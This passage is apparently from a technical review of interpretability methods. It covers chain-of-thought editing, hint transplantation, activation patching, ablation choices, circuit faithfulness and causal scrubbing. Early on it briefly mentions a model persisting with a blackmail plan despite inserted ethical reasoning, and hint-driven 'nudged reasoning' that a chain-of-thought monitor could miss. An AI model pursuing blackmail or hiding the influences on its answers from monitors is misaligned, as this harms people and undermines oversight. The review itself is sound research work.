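The models recovered from nearly all of them. In most conditions, almost every problem still had at least five correct continuations out of eight. A fall from eight correct continuations to five wouldn't change this measure, but the share of problems with all eight correct also stayed high. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B still scored 99.1% after five wrong steps in a row, while the smallest model fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

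When a paragraph about slavery was inserted into one model's reasoning about a two-digit number, the model noted the change of subject and returned to its problem. Across the models, expressions of doubt such as "Wait" became more common after most insertions and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Even inserting a correct step from another model could make a model stop and check.

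This recovery complicates the experiment, but it is also a property of the model. A model that returns to its blackmail plan after an experimenter writes an ethical concern into its reasoning may be doing much the same thing as one that returns to a calculation after an inserted paragraph about slavery. Recovery is easier in maths problems, though, because the model can work out the answer again and notice a contradiction, while it has no comparable way to check a decision about blackmail.

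The reasoning can also change a lot while the answer stays the same. The Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning at least 53% longer on average in every model, but researchers who measured only the final answers would conclude that the paragraph did almost nothing.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, though GPT-5.1 rated 92% to 98% of a sample of paraphrases as keeping the meaning. Von Recum and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 15.3% of sentences in ordinary reasoning, but in only 6.8% of paraphrased sentences and 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote next. They conclude that the models continued in the more assertive style and corrected themselves less. That explanation is plausible, but paraphrasing also changed all the reasoning up to that point, while the other edits changed a single step. Testing paraphrases that keep every expression of doubt would show how much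 of the damage came from losing them.

In another test, on the logic problems, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each change. When the change was the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted a tenth of the way through, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems with mostly correct answers by 20.5 percentage points. When the change was a wrong step at the same point, it raised the share by only 0.9 points. These models often write "Wait" themselves, so text added by hand can be on-policy and have a large effect.

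*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that foreign sentences fail because models recognise tampering with their reasoning. The four open models tested detected edits no better than chance without a warning, and only modestly better with one. They were about as good at detecting edits to other models' reasoning as to their own.

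When told that someone had inserted a step, the models tested correctly located an irrelevant one in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions, but they located paraphrased or deleted steps in less than 10%. So if inserting a short, relevant expression of doubt fails, the reason is probably not that the model identified it as an edit. The model may still have rejected it as unhelpful, which it can do without detecting the edit.

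Foreign text can also have a large effect when it adds something useful. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) reports that inserting eight tokens from a second model early in the reasoning improved success on problems that the first model had failed in four attempts. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a robot controller that reasons in text before it acts. Corrupting the instruction lowered the robot's success rate from 97.3% to 11.5%, and inserting the correct reasoning raised it to 59.3%. The inserted reasoning supplied information that the corrupted instruction lacked, whereas a sentence like "I'm not sure about this" supplies very little.

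### Transplanting reasoning from a hinted prompt

Macar and colleagues also moved whole stretches of reasoning from one prompt to another. They tested a small version of DeepSeek R1 on multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions where a hint towards a wrong answer made that answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

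They then cut the chain after its first sentence, placed that sentence after the same question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. Any remaining influence of the hint had to come through the transplanted sentences. Activation patching similarly transplants internal states instead of sentences.

The hinted answer became more common, usually gradually, as the transplanted text grew longer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly influences many choices about which facts to recall or whether to reconsider. A monitor looking for one false statement might then find nothing. The result also shows that text from a different context can strongly affect the answer. The prompts differ only in the hint, so the model could plausibly have written many of the same sentences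 without the hint.

However, every chosen chain ended with the hinted answer, so the later sentences were bound to favour it. A chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably produce a rising curve too. The gradual rise is evidence that no single sentence was decisive, but it doesn't show how much of the bias came from the hint. To measure that, the researchers could transplant unhinted chains that reached the same answer, or choose hinted chains without looking at their answers.

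A comparison across all the chains gives more direct evidence. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, and the hint caused this difference, since the researchers controlled whether it was there. If "Wait" helps models correct themselves here as it did on the logic problems, the hint may lead to wrong answers partly by making the model less likely to check its reasoning.

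## Noise or swapped names in tracing a recalled fact

Researchers often explain activation patching with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a language model completes with "Paris". They use the method to find which internal states carry the information that leads to "Paris". *PatchLens* (2026) uses this example to teach the method to non-experts.

### Three runs of one model

1. **Clean run.** She runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations.
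2. **Corrupted run.** She damages or replaces the subject and runs the model again. With "The Colosseum is in", the answer becomes "Rome".
3. **Patched run.** She repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one activation with the saved value from the same layer and position. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to shift the answer in this context. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows where the copied activations have the most effect.

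One way to measure the shift uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalized logit difference is

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

If LD is 5 in the clean run, −5 in the corrupted run and −3 in the patched run, the effect is 2/10, or 0.2. On this scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery.

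### Noise on the subject's embeddings

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) kept the prompt and added random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens when they enter the network, instead of swapping in a second landmark. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so it moved a token's vector about three times as far as a typical embedding lies from the average one, producing a vector that no token has.

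Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the lost points. Restoring a single module had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers at a time to see which parts of the network were responsible. At the subject's last token, the MLPs (modules that process each position separately) recovered up to 6.6 points, while attention, which moves information between positions, recovered 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as they process its last token.

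They also varied the noise, for example by matching its mean and covariance to those of real embeddings, and found a similar pattern. But every variant was noise, so this check couldn't show whether swapping in a real subject would give the same map.

### The same test with another real subject

Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran that comparison on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They collected 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers, and used each prompt in turn as the clean one. They then restored five adjacent MLPs at the subject's last token. Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping in the other subject produced no salient peak there, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

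Restoring several layers together also made the peak higher. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring a window of five layers gave a peak 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP at a time, the middle layers showed a weak peak or none, with either noise or swapped names.

The two corruptions remove different information, which could explain part of the gap. Noise can destroy everything the subject's tokens convey, including that the subject is a famous building, while a swap from one landmark to another changes only which building it is. If the middle layers compute both the subject's type and its location, restoring them will recover more after noise than after a swap, even if the noise hasn't made the model malfunction. Swapping between different types of subject, such as a landmark and a person, would help test this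 with ordinary text.

The swap results are also consistent with part of the original conclusion. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens. In terms of probability, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens with swapping and 1.74 times with noise. In terms of logit difference, the ratios were 1.22 and 0.77. The last token therefore stood out more with swapping on both measures, but the choice of measure changed the ratio at least as much as the choice of corruption did.

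Noise doesn't always exaggerate how concentrated a computation is. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, swapping gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did, and on multiplication the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. Zhang and Nanda state explicitly that they aren't claiming results from noise are illusory or overly inflated.

Researchers still use noise to trace facts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that send each token through only some of their modules. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again finds a concentration in early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. It supports this location with a gradient-based attribution score and by switching off MLPs, neither of which needs a noised subject. The location is therefore probably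 not just a product of the noise, but the checks don't establish how high the peak should be.

A newer comparison separates the effect of strange vectors from that of missing information. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a Latin phrase that makes an eight-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. They replaced the phrase's embeddings with either noise or the embeddings of random common words such as "the" and "of". In six of ten cases, noise made the model write nonsense such as repeated characters or code fragments.

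Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect after noise was added and 47% after random common words were substituted. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points, so the broad account of the mechanism still held. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap at layer 3 to noise at the other positions, which left later attention heads with nothing usable to combine with the restored state. A string of random common words isn't ordinary text either, but the model has processed each of its vectors before.

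### John, Mary and the attention heads

Zhang and Nanda's second comparison used the indirect object task, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this task in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name into the answer.

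Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 sentences, either by adding noise to it or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They restored one head at a time and flagged heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. In the table, a label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Corruption and measure | Flagged as helpful | Flagged as harmful |
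|---|---|---|
| Swap, logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap, probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise, probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Adding noise gave a misleading result for attention head 0.10. On ordinary sentences, this head helps the model predict "Mary" by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling the repetition. After noise, restoring the head's clean output made "Mary" less probable, so the head looked harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the earliest layers most because they receive the altered embedding directly.

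With logit difference, though, the two corruptions give different results for only one head, 3.0, which belongs to the known circuit and is detected with noise but not with the swap. The results differ more with probability, partly because it can't fall below zero. After the swap, the probability of "Mary" is already 0.03, so a harmful head such as 11.10 has little room to lower it.

Zhang and Nanda also found that on clean sentences, the name mover heads give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. The swap preserves this pattern with the names reversed, but noise splits the attention between Mary (0.26) and John (0.21). They take this as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information.

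An even split might also be a sensible response to missing information. In "When John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to", either name could follow, so a model working normally might also divide its attention between the two names. Measuring the name movers' attention on such sentences would show how much of the split comes from the noise itself.

A repair experiment gives better evidence that noise disrupts the model. Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that steer attention away from John. This raised the normalized logit difference to 1.04 after a name swap, a full recovery, but to only 0.49 after noise, so the noise had disrupted something besides the output of those heads. They call their evidence tentative but recommend swapping whenever suitable pairs exist.

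### Damage that the model repairs

Corruption doesn't always remove the information a researcher intends it to. Meng and colleagues found that noise with a third of their usual standard deviation had too little effect for tracing. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters recover when words are deleted or replaced with function words, letters are scrambled, or irrelevant sentences are added. They also trained two small attention-only models to continue number sequences, using only clean sequences. These models often gave the right answer even when some of the numbers were wrong. A model can therefore still work on an off-distribution input.

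Garg and Beck patched clean activations into the damaged runs. In the larger of the two small models, patching a damaged position at the first layer had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching an undamaged position had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all the effect came from patching the last position. The large models showed the same progression at varying depths.

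The start and end of this progression would look much the same if the model repaired nothing, as with Abdelsalam and colleagues' conflicting functions. The crossover in between is more informative, but linking it to repair would require a comparison with inputs the model failed to repair.

The result still matters for fact tracing because, if a model partly reconstructs a noised subject from the surrounding words, the patching map combines ordinary recall with that reconstruction. But Garg and Beck chose damage that left the correct answer unchanged, whereas Meng and colleagues needed damage that made the model lose the answer, so the amount of reconstruction in fact tracing is unknown.

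### What swapping costs

Researchers can apply noise to any subject automatically, whereas a swap needs a suitable replacement name with the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda could pair the Eiffel Tower with Kyoto's Kinkakuji Temple, but many facts have no replacement name of the right kind and length. Garg and Beck faced the same restriction and could patch the large models only for word replacements and misspellings.

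*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) relaxes the requirement that both sentences have the same number of tokens. It builds them from a template and matches the last token of each region, such as the subject or the verb, so "author" and "authors" can have different token counts. When the counts differ, all the later words still shift position, which is an off-target change.

A swap also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need a country. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states more strongly that the corrupted prompt "essentially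 defines the task".

Small changes to the names illustrate this. The original order is John, Mary, John, and the answer is Mary, the second name.

| New order of names | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | The answer is John, the first name | The answer's identity and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | The answer is John, still the second name | The answer's identity but not its position |
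| John, Mary, Alice | No name occurs twice | The detection of a repeated name |

The selectivity of a swap is useful when a researcher knows what she wants to isolate. Overwriting an activation with zeros or an average, by contrast, can remove everything the activation carries. But a swap may miss components that are essential to the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that, after a swap, the logit difference can make a patch that merely damages the model look helpful, because the corrupted model starts out strongly favouring the wrong answer. In the numerical example above, suppose a patch left the model with no preference between "Paris" and "Rome". LD would rise from −5 to 0, an apparent recovery of 0.5, even if the patch had restored no information about the Eiffel Tower. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

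A patched run can also be unusual even when both prompts are ordinary. Here it combines a state saved from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with a run on a sentence about the Colosseum, and perhaps no prompt would produce that mixture. A later case covers the hidden pathways that such mixtures can activate.

### Restoring an answer or breaking it

Both fact-tracing studies copied clean activations into a corrupted run, a method Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising, even if the corruption involves no random noise. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

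Suppose a model gives the right answer only if components A and B both carry the right information. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run ruins the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer and corrupting A alone does nothing.

| How A and B combine | Effect of denoising A | Effect of noising A | Noising minus denoising |
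|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

*PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. The first row is a counterexample because A carries relevant information but can't restore the answer without B.

A successful restoration can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's copying in the clean run and so restores the answer by itself. Noising identifies both the neuron and the head.

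### How far apart the two runs are

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the quantity in the table's last column. They call it an interaction effect, because it measures how much a component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is a real property of the computation, not a measurement error, and noising includes it while denoising doesn't. They prove that

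|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two runs, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and K is the greatest curvature of the later computation between the runs. If the later computation is linear there, K is zero and the two directions agree. Otherwise the interaction can grow as the runs move apart. For six heads in GPT-2 small, it grew roughly in proportion to how far the patch moved the head's output.

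On the indirect object task, rankings of the attention heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names. The correlation was 0.509 with unrelated names, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Name mover head 9.9 had the largest denoising effect of any head in GPT-2 small, 2.575, but a noising effect of only 0.294. Four backup heads, which behave like name movers, fell from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th.

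Redundancy may not explain this, because for three of those four backup heads, the effect was about the same whether or not Vaidyanathan and colleagues had disabled the name movers. Only tests on groups of heads could show that.

Ranking by denoising alone has the opposite fault. With unrelated names, it scored most of the heads that detect the repeated "John" near zero, because their signal is of little use when the rest of the model is processing a sentence without a repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. Computing the interaction for a single component takes four runs.

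These results don't explain the dispute over the layer-16 peak, because both sides used denoising, which leaves the interaction out, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared real prompts, not noised embeddings. The results do show that choosing very similar prompts has a drawback. Noising ranks head 5.5 second with unrelated names, but would rank it outside the top 26 with swapped names. Zhang and Nanda did identify that head when they swapped only the second "John", so which names a researcher swaps can matter as much as how similar the prompts are.

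## Switching off parts of a network with zeros, averages or values from other inputs

A circuit is a small set of components that seems to carry out a task. Researchers measure its faithfulness by switching off the rest of the network and checking how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 small has to choose "Mary" over "John", scored 87%. The score depends on what researchers substitute for the switched-off outputs, because components, like words, have no neutral value.

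### Four values for "off"

Let A(x) be a component's output on input x. The common ablations replace it as follows.

| Ablation | What replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The average of A over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample | A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random |
| Optimal | The constant a* that keeps the model's output as close as possible, on average, to its usual output |

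In resampling, the researcher averages the effects of many randomly drawn activations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from mean ablation, which inserts a single average activation. Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). In practice, researchers have to search for a*. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

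Averages are suspect when a component carries discrete information. Suppose component A writes +1 if the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 if it is plural, and the two are equally common. The mean is 0, which A never writes. Now suppose a later component squares A's output to check whether the sentence has a subject that needs a verb. The square is normally 1 for every sentence, but mean ablation makes it 0. The model may then stop predicting a verb, although the researcher only meant to remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

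Resampling always sets A to +1 or −1, so A² stays at 1. But in "The keys to the cabinet", half the draws will mark the subject as singular. If a second component B still writes −1, and the model chooses "are" whenever A + B is negative, the sum on those draws changes from −2 to 0, which favors neither verb. Each component could produce its value normally, but +1 from A and −1 from B never occur together. Mean ablation works better for the choice of verb here, because the sum is −1 and the model still chooses "are".

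Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of information that is false or contradicts what other components carry. Only deletion shows how much the model depends on the component, so an ablation that also spoofs fails to isolate that dependence. All four ablations delete all of A's information about the particular input, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

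Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, it did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as replacement with zeros. Most of a typical component's apparent importance with the other three methods therefore came from the replacement value.

However, a* may do more than remove information. Although it is the same for every input, it can still encode a fact about the whole task, such as that the next word should be a name. If a researcher fits such constants for everything outside a circuit, they may do part of what the switched-off components did. Means can do this too, but she doesn't tune them to improve the score. a* also need not be a value that the component ever produces, so optimal ablation reduces spoofing without guaranteeing support.

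### Re-scoring the indirect object circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took Wang and colleagues' circuit and varied the details of its test. The score is the logit difference recovered:

100 × (circuit's logit for the right name − its logit for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full model).

Wang and colleagues had obtained the original 87% by replacing the outputs of whole components with means, except at the token positions where the circuit was supposed to use those outputs. They computed the means from about seven sentences per template, each with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

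| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Resampled values instead of means | Lower |
| Ablating connections (edges) instead of whole components (nodes) | Much higher |
| Ablating the other components at every position and keeping the circuit's at every position | Lower |
| More sentences in the reference set for the means | Steadily higher |
| Averaging each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

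The drop under resampling was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues say such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident in their circuit.

Node ablation keeps every connection between the circuit's components, even those the circuit leaves out. Edge ablation cuts those as well. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its edges, so edge ablation at the specified positions best matches their hypothesis. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The connections left out of the circuit must have been weakening that preference.

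Edge ablation doesn't always raise the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five models. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of the selected components than when they kept only the selected connections. Much of the accuracy in those circuits depended on connections that the search had left out.

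The order of averaging matters because the denominator, the full model's preference for the right name, is small on some prompts. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the averages gives 89%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model had almost no preference on them. Even without these outliers the scores varied widely, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on many individual sentences.

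Resampling can lower a score by spoofing, as happened with a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's activations with means, the model was right about a third of the time, as if guessing. With resampled values its accuracy was 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The original work tried to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

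*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses mean ablation. It subtracts the score of a fully ablated model from the circuit's score, as Naganna and colleagues did, so that guessing doesn't count toward the result. But the subtracted score also depends on which ablation is used.

### How the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts isn't enough to define the best circuit, because the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so we know how it works. At each position in a string, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters.

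Those positions are the same in every input, so resampling replaces their values with identical ones and the circuit can leave that connection out. The circuit must include it under zero ablation, which destroys those values. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when grading three search methods based on resampling. All three appeared to make mistakes, but they got perfect scores when graded against the resampling circuit.

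The same choice arises in the indirect object task, where zero and mean ablation are both valid but test different claims about the circuit. Zero ablation also removes information that all the sentences share, so the circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name. Mean ablation can keep that information in the averages, so the circuit only has to select the right name.

This explains the difference between zeros and the other values well, but it explains the rest of the table less well. Means and resampled values are both supposed to keep what is constant across the reference set and remove what varies, so the lower scores under resampling are probably due more to contradictory values than to a change of task. The size of the reference set doesn't change the task either. A mean over seven sentences still reflects their particular names, and a larger set averages more of that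 out.

The type of ablation also affects which components a search selects. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, searched for circuits in a small model that edits strings of symbols. Searches using zeros selected notably different nodes from searches using means, even when the zero-ablated circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well.

### Testing what each component does

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, uses resampling to test explanations of what the components inside a circuit compute, which switching off everything outside the circuit doesn't test. The researcher hypothesises which components matter and what simple quantity each one represents. If the hypothesis is right, any two inputs with the same value of that quantity should be interchangeable for that component.

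If, as hypothesized, A represents only whether the subject is singular or plural, its activation for "The keys" should be replaceable with its activation for "The dogs". The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each important component, it draws a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, then does the same for the components that feed into it. Components that are unimportant under the hypothesis get their values from any input. The algorithm makes all these swaps in a single run, and the researcher compares the average performance over many runs with the intact model's.

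Redwood Research prefers resampling to zeros and means because it better matches the claim being tested. People who say a component doesn't matter usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work if the output were constant. Resampling keeps the usual distribution of outputs and breaks only its link to the current input.

The researchers tested explanations of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels, two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84%, and the full version recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they are harder to satisfy. The researchers also tested explanations of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after the next "A". The simple textbook account recovered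 35%. After the researchers expanded it to include comparisons of three consecutive tokens and other routes for information, it recovered 86%.

A failure shows that the model's performance depends on something the hypothesis says is irrelevant. It doesn't show where the error is, or whether the error matters on ordinary inputs. A test of the full parentheses hypothesis could combine activations from 51 inputs in one run, a mixture that no real input would produce. A component that is inactive on every real input might respond to contradictions in that mixture and lower the score. The hypothesis would then be false as a claim about all permitted swaps, but it could still describe how the model handles ordinary text.

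Passing a causal scrubbing test shows that the model performs about as well on average after the swaps the hypothesis permits. A vague hypothesis can pass easily because it permits few swaps. Causal scrubbing also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. And leaving out a component that works against the right answer can make an incomplete explanation look complete. For example, if a heuristic recovers 80% of performance when such components are scrubbed but only 60% when they are working, some other mechanism accounts for the missing 20 points, and the higher score would hide it.

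One of the method's developers at Redwood Research later wrote that it mainly produced negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability work after a few months. He suspected that few others adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad. Other researchers have used it on toy models, where some explanations held up well.

### Repeating a study with a second ablation

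Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, science questions and the indirect object task.

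For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used one of two fast approximations to activation patching, EAP-IG or RelP, to select the top 10% of parts. A task's circuit contained the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with individual neurons.

With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's own circuit at the component level, but only 3.9% at the neuron level. To test the circuits causally, each one was set to zero while the rest of the model ran, and then the tests were repeated with means from altered versions of the task's prompts instead of zeros. Necessity in the table is the extra accuracy lost compared with ablating a random set of the same size and composition, as a share of the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by ablating the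 task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits, in percentage points.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

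The main causal findings held under both ablations. Component circuits were necessary on average but hardly specific, while neuron circuits were necessary and much more specific. But the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to 0.39 and 0.36 in the two Llama models, and its neuron circuits for addition became more specific in three of the five models.

Mean ablation also weakens an objection to the finding that component circuits have low specificity. These circuits consist largely of MLP blocks that many tasks share, and setting a whole block to zero might harm any task simply by removing values that later layers always need. Using means restores the typical values, yet the gap stays small. Li and Subramani didn't try resampled or optimal values, so their results don't show whether the findings would hold with those.

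The researchers found this consistency by comparing which parts the attribution methods selected, before switching anything off, so the finding doesn't depend on the type of ablation.

These results are probably steadier than the indirect object circuit's score because they are comparisons. Subtracting the effect of ablating one set of parts from the effect of ablating another largely cancels the harm that ablation does to any set. Li and Subramani also removed only the circuit, whereas a faithfulness test removes nearly everything outside it. But comparing components doesn't guarantee stability. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used the indirect object task to test how well different rankings find backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which ablates heads together, scored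 between 0.941 and 0.974 under four kinds of replacement.

In Li and Subramani's study, the method used to find a circuit mattered more than the value used to switch it off. For component circuits, replacing zeros with means changed average necessity by 0.03, while replacing EAP-IG with RelP lowered it by about 0.45. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap score of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56.

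## Swapping internal states and the hidden pathways this can open

Copying part of an activation between two ordinary runs can create a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with an example in two dimensions. Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, and the states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. One input gives the state c + (r, 0), at the right-hand edge of the disc, and another gives c + (0, r), at the top. Taking the first number from one state and the second from the other gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

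√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r,

so it lies outside the disc.

Most swaps in this example stay inside the disc. If the states are spread evenly over it, only about 9% of random pairs give a state outside it. But Grant and colleagues also prove that swaps are certain to stay within a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A disc is missing some of these combinations, and among shapes without dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain them all.

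### Learning which direction to swap

The choice of axes therefore matters, and single neurons often work poorly because a network can spread one variable over several of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new axes. The paper's small example network outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1. The network adds its two hidden units, subtracts 1.8, and checks whether the result is positive.

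The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes the two. Suppose a researcher believes that the first hidden unit stores the first input. She copies that unit's value on [1, 1], which is 0.60, into the run on [0, 1], where the second unit is 0.94. If she were right, the output would now be "true", but it is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". Rotating the hidden state back gives two coordinates that equal the inputs. If she swaps the first of these and then restores the rotation, the units become 0.60 and 1.28, exactly as on [1, 1], and the output is 0.08, which is "true". This swap stays natural because all four combinations of inputs occur.

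In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS finds one by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that she thinks the network follows. The algorithm determines which answer should result when one of its variables takes its value from another input, and DAS adjusts the rotation until swaps produce those answers as often as possible. For a single direction v of length 1, the swapped state is

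h_new = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended distributed alignment search (DAS) to Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates a variable needs. Training in both versions rewards swaps that give the predicted answer, whether or not the resulting internal state is one the model would produce on ordinary inputs.

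### Harmless and pernicious divergence

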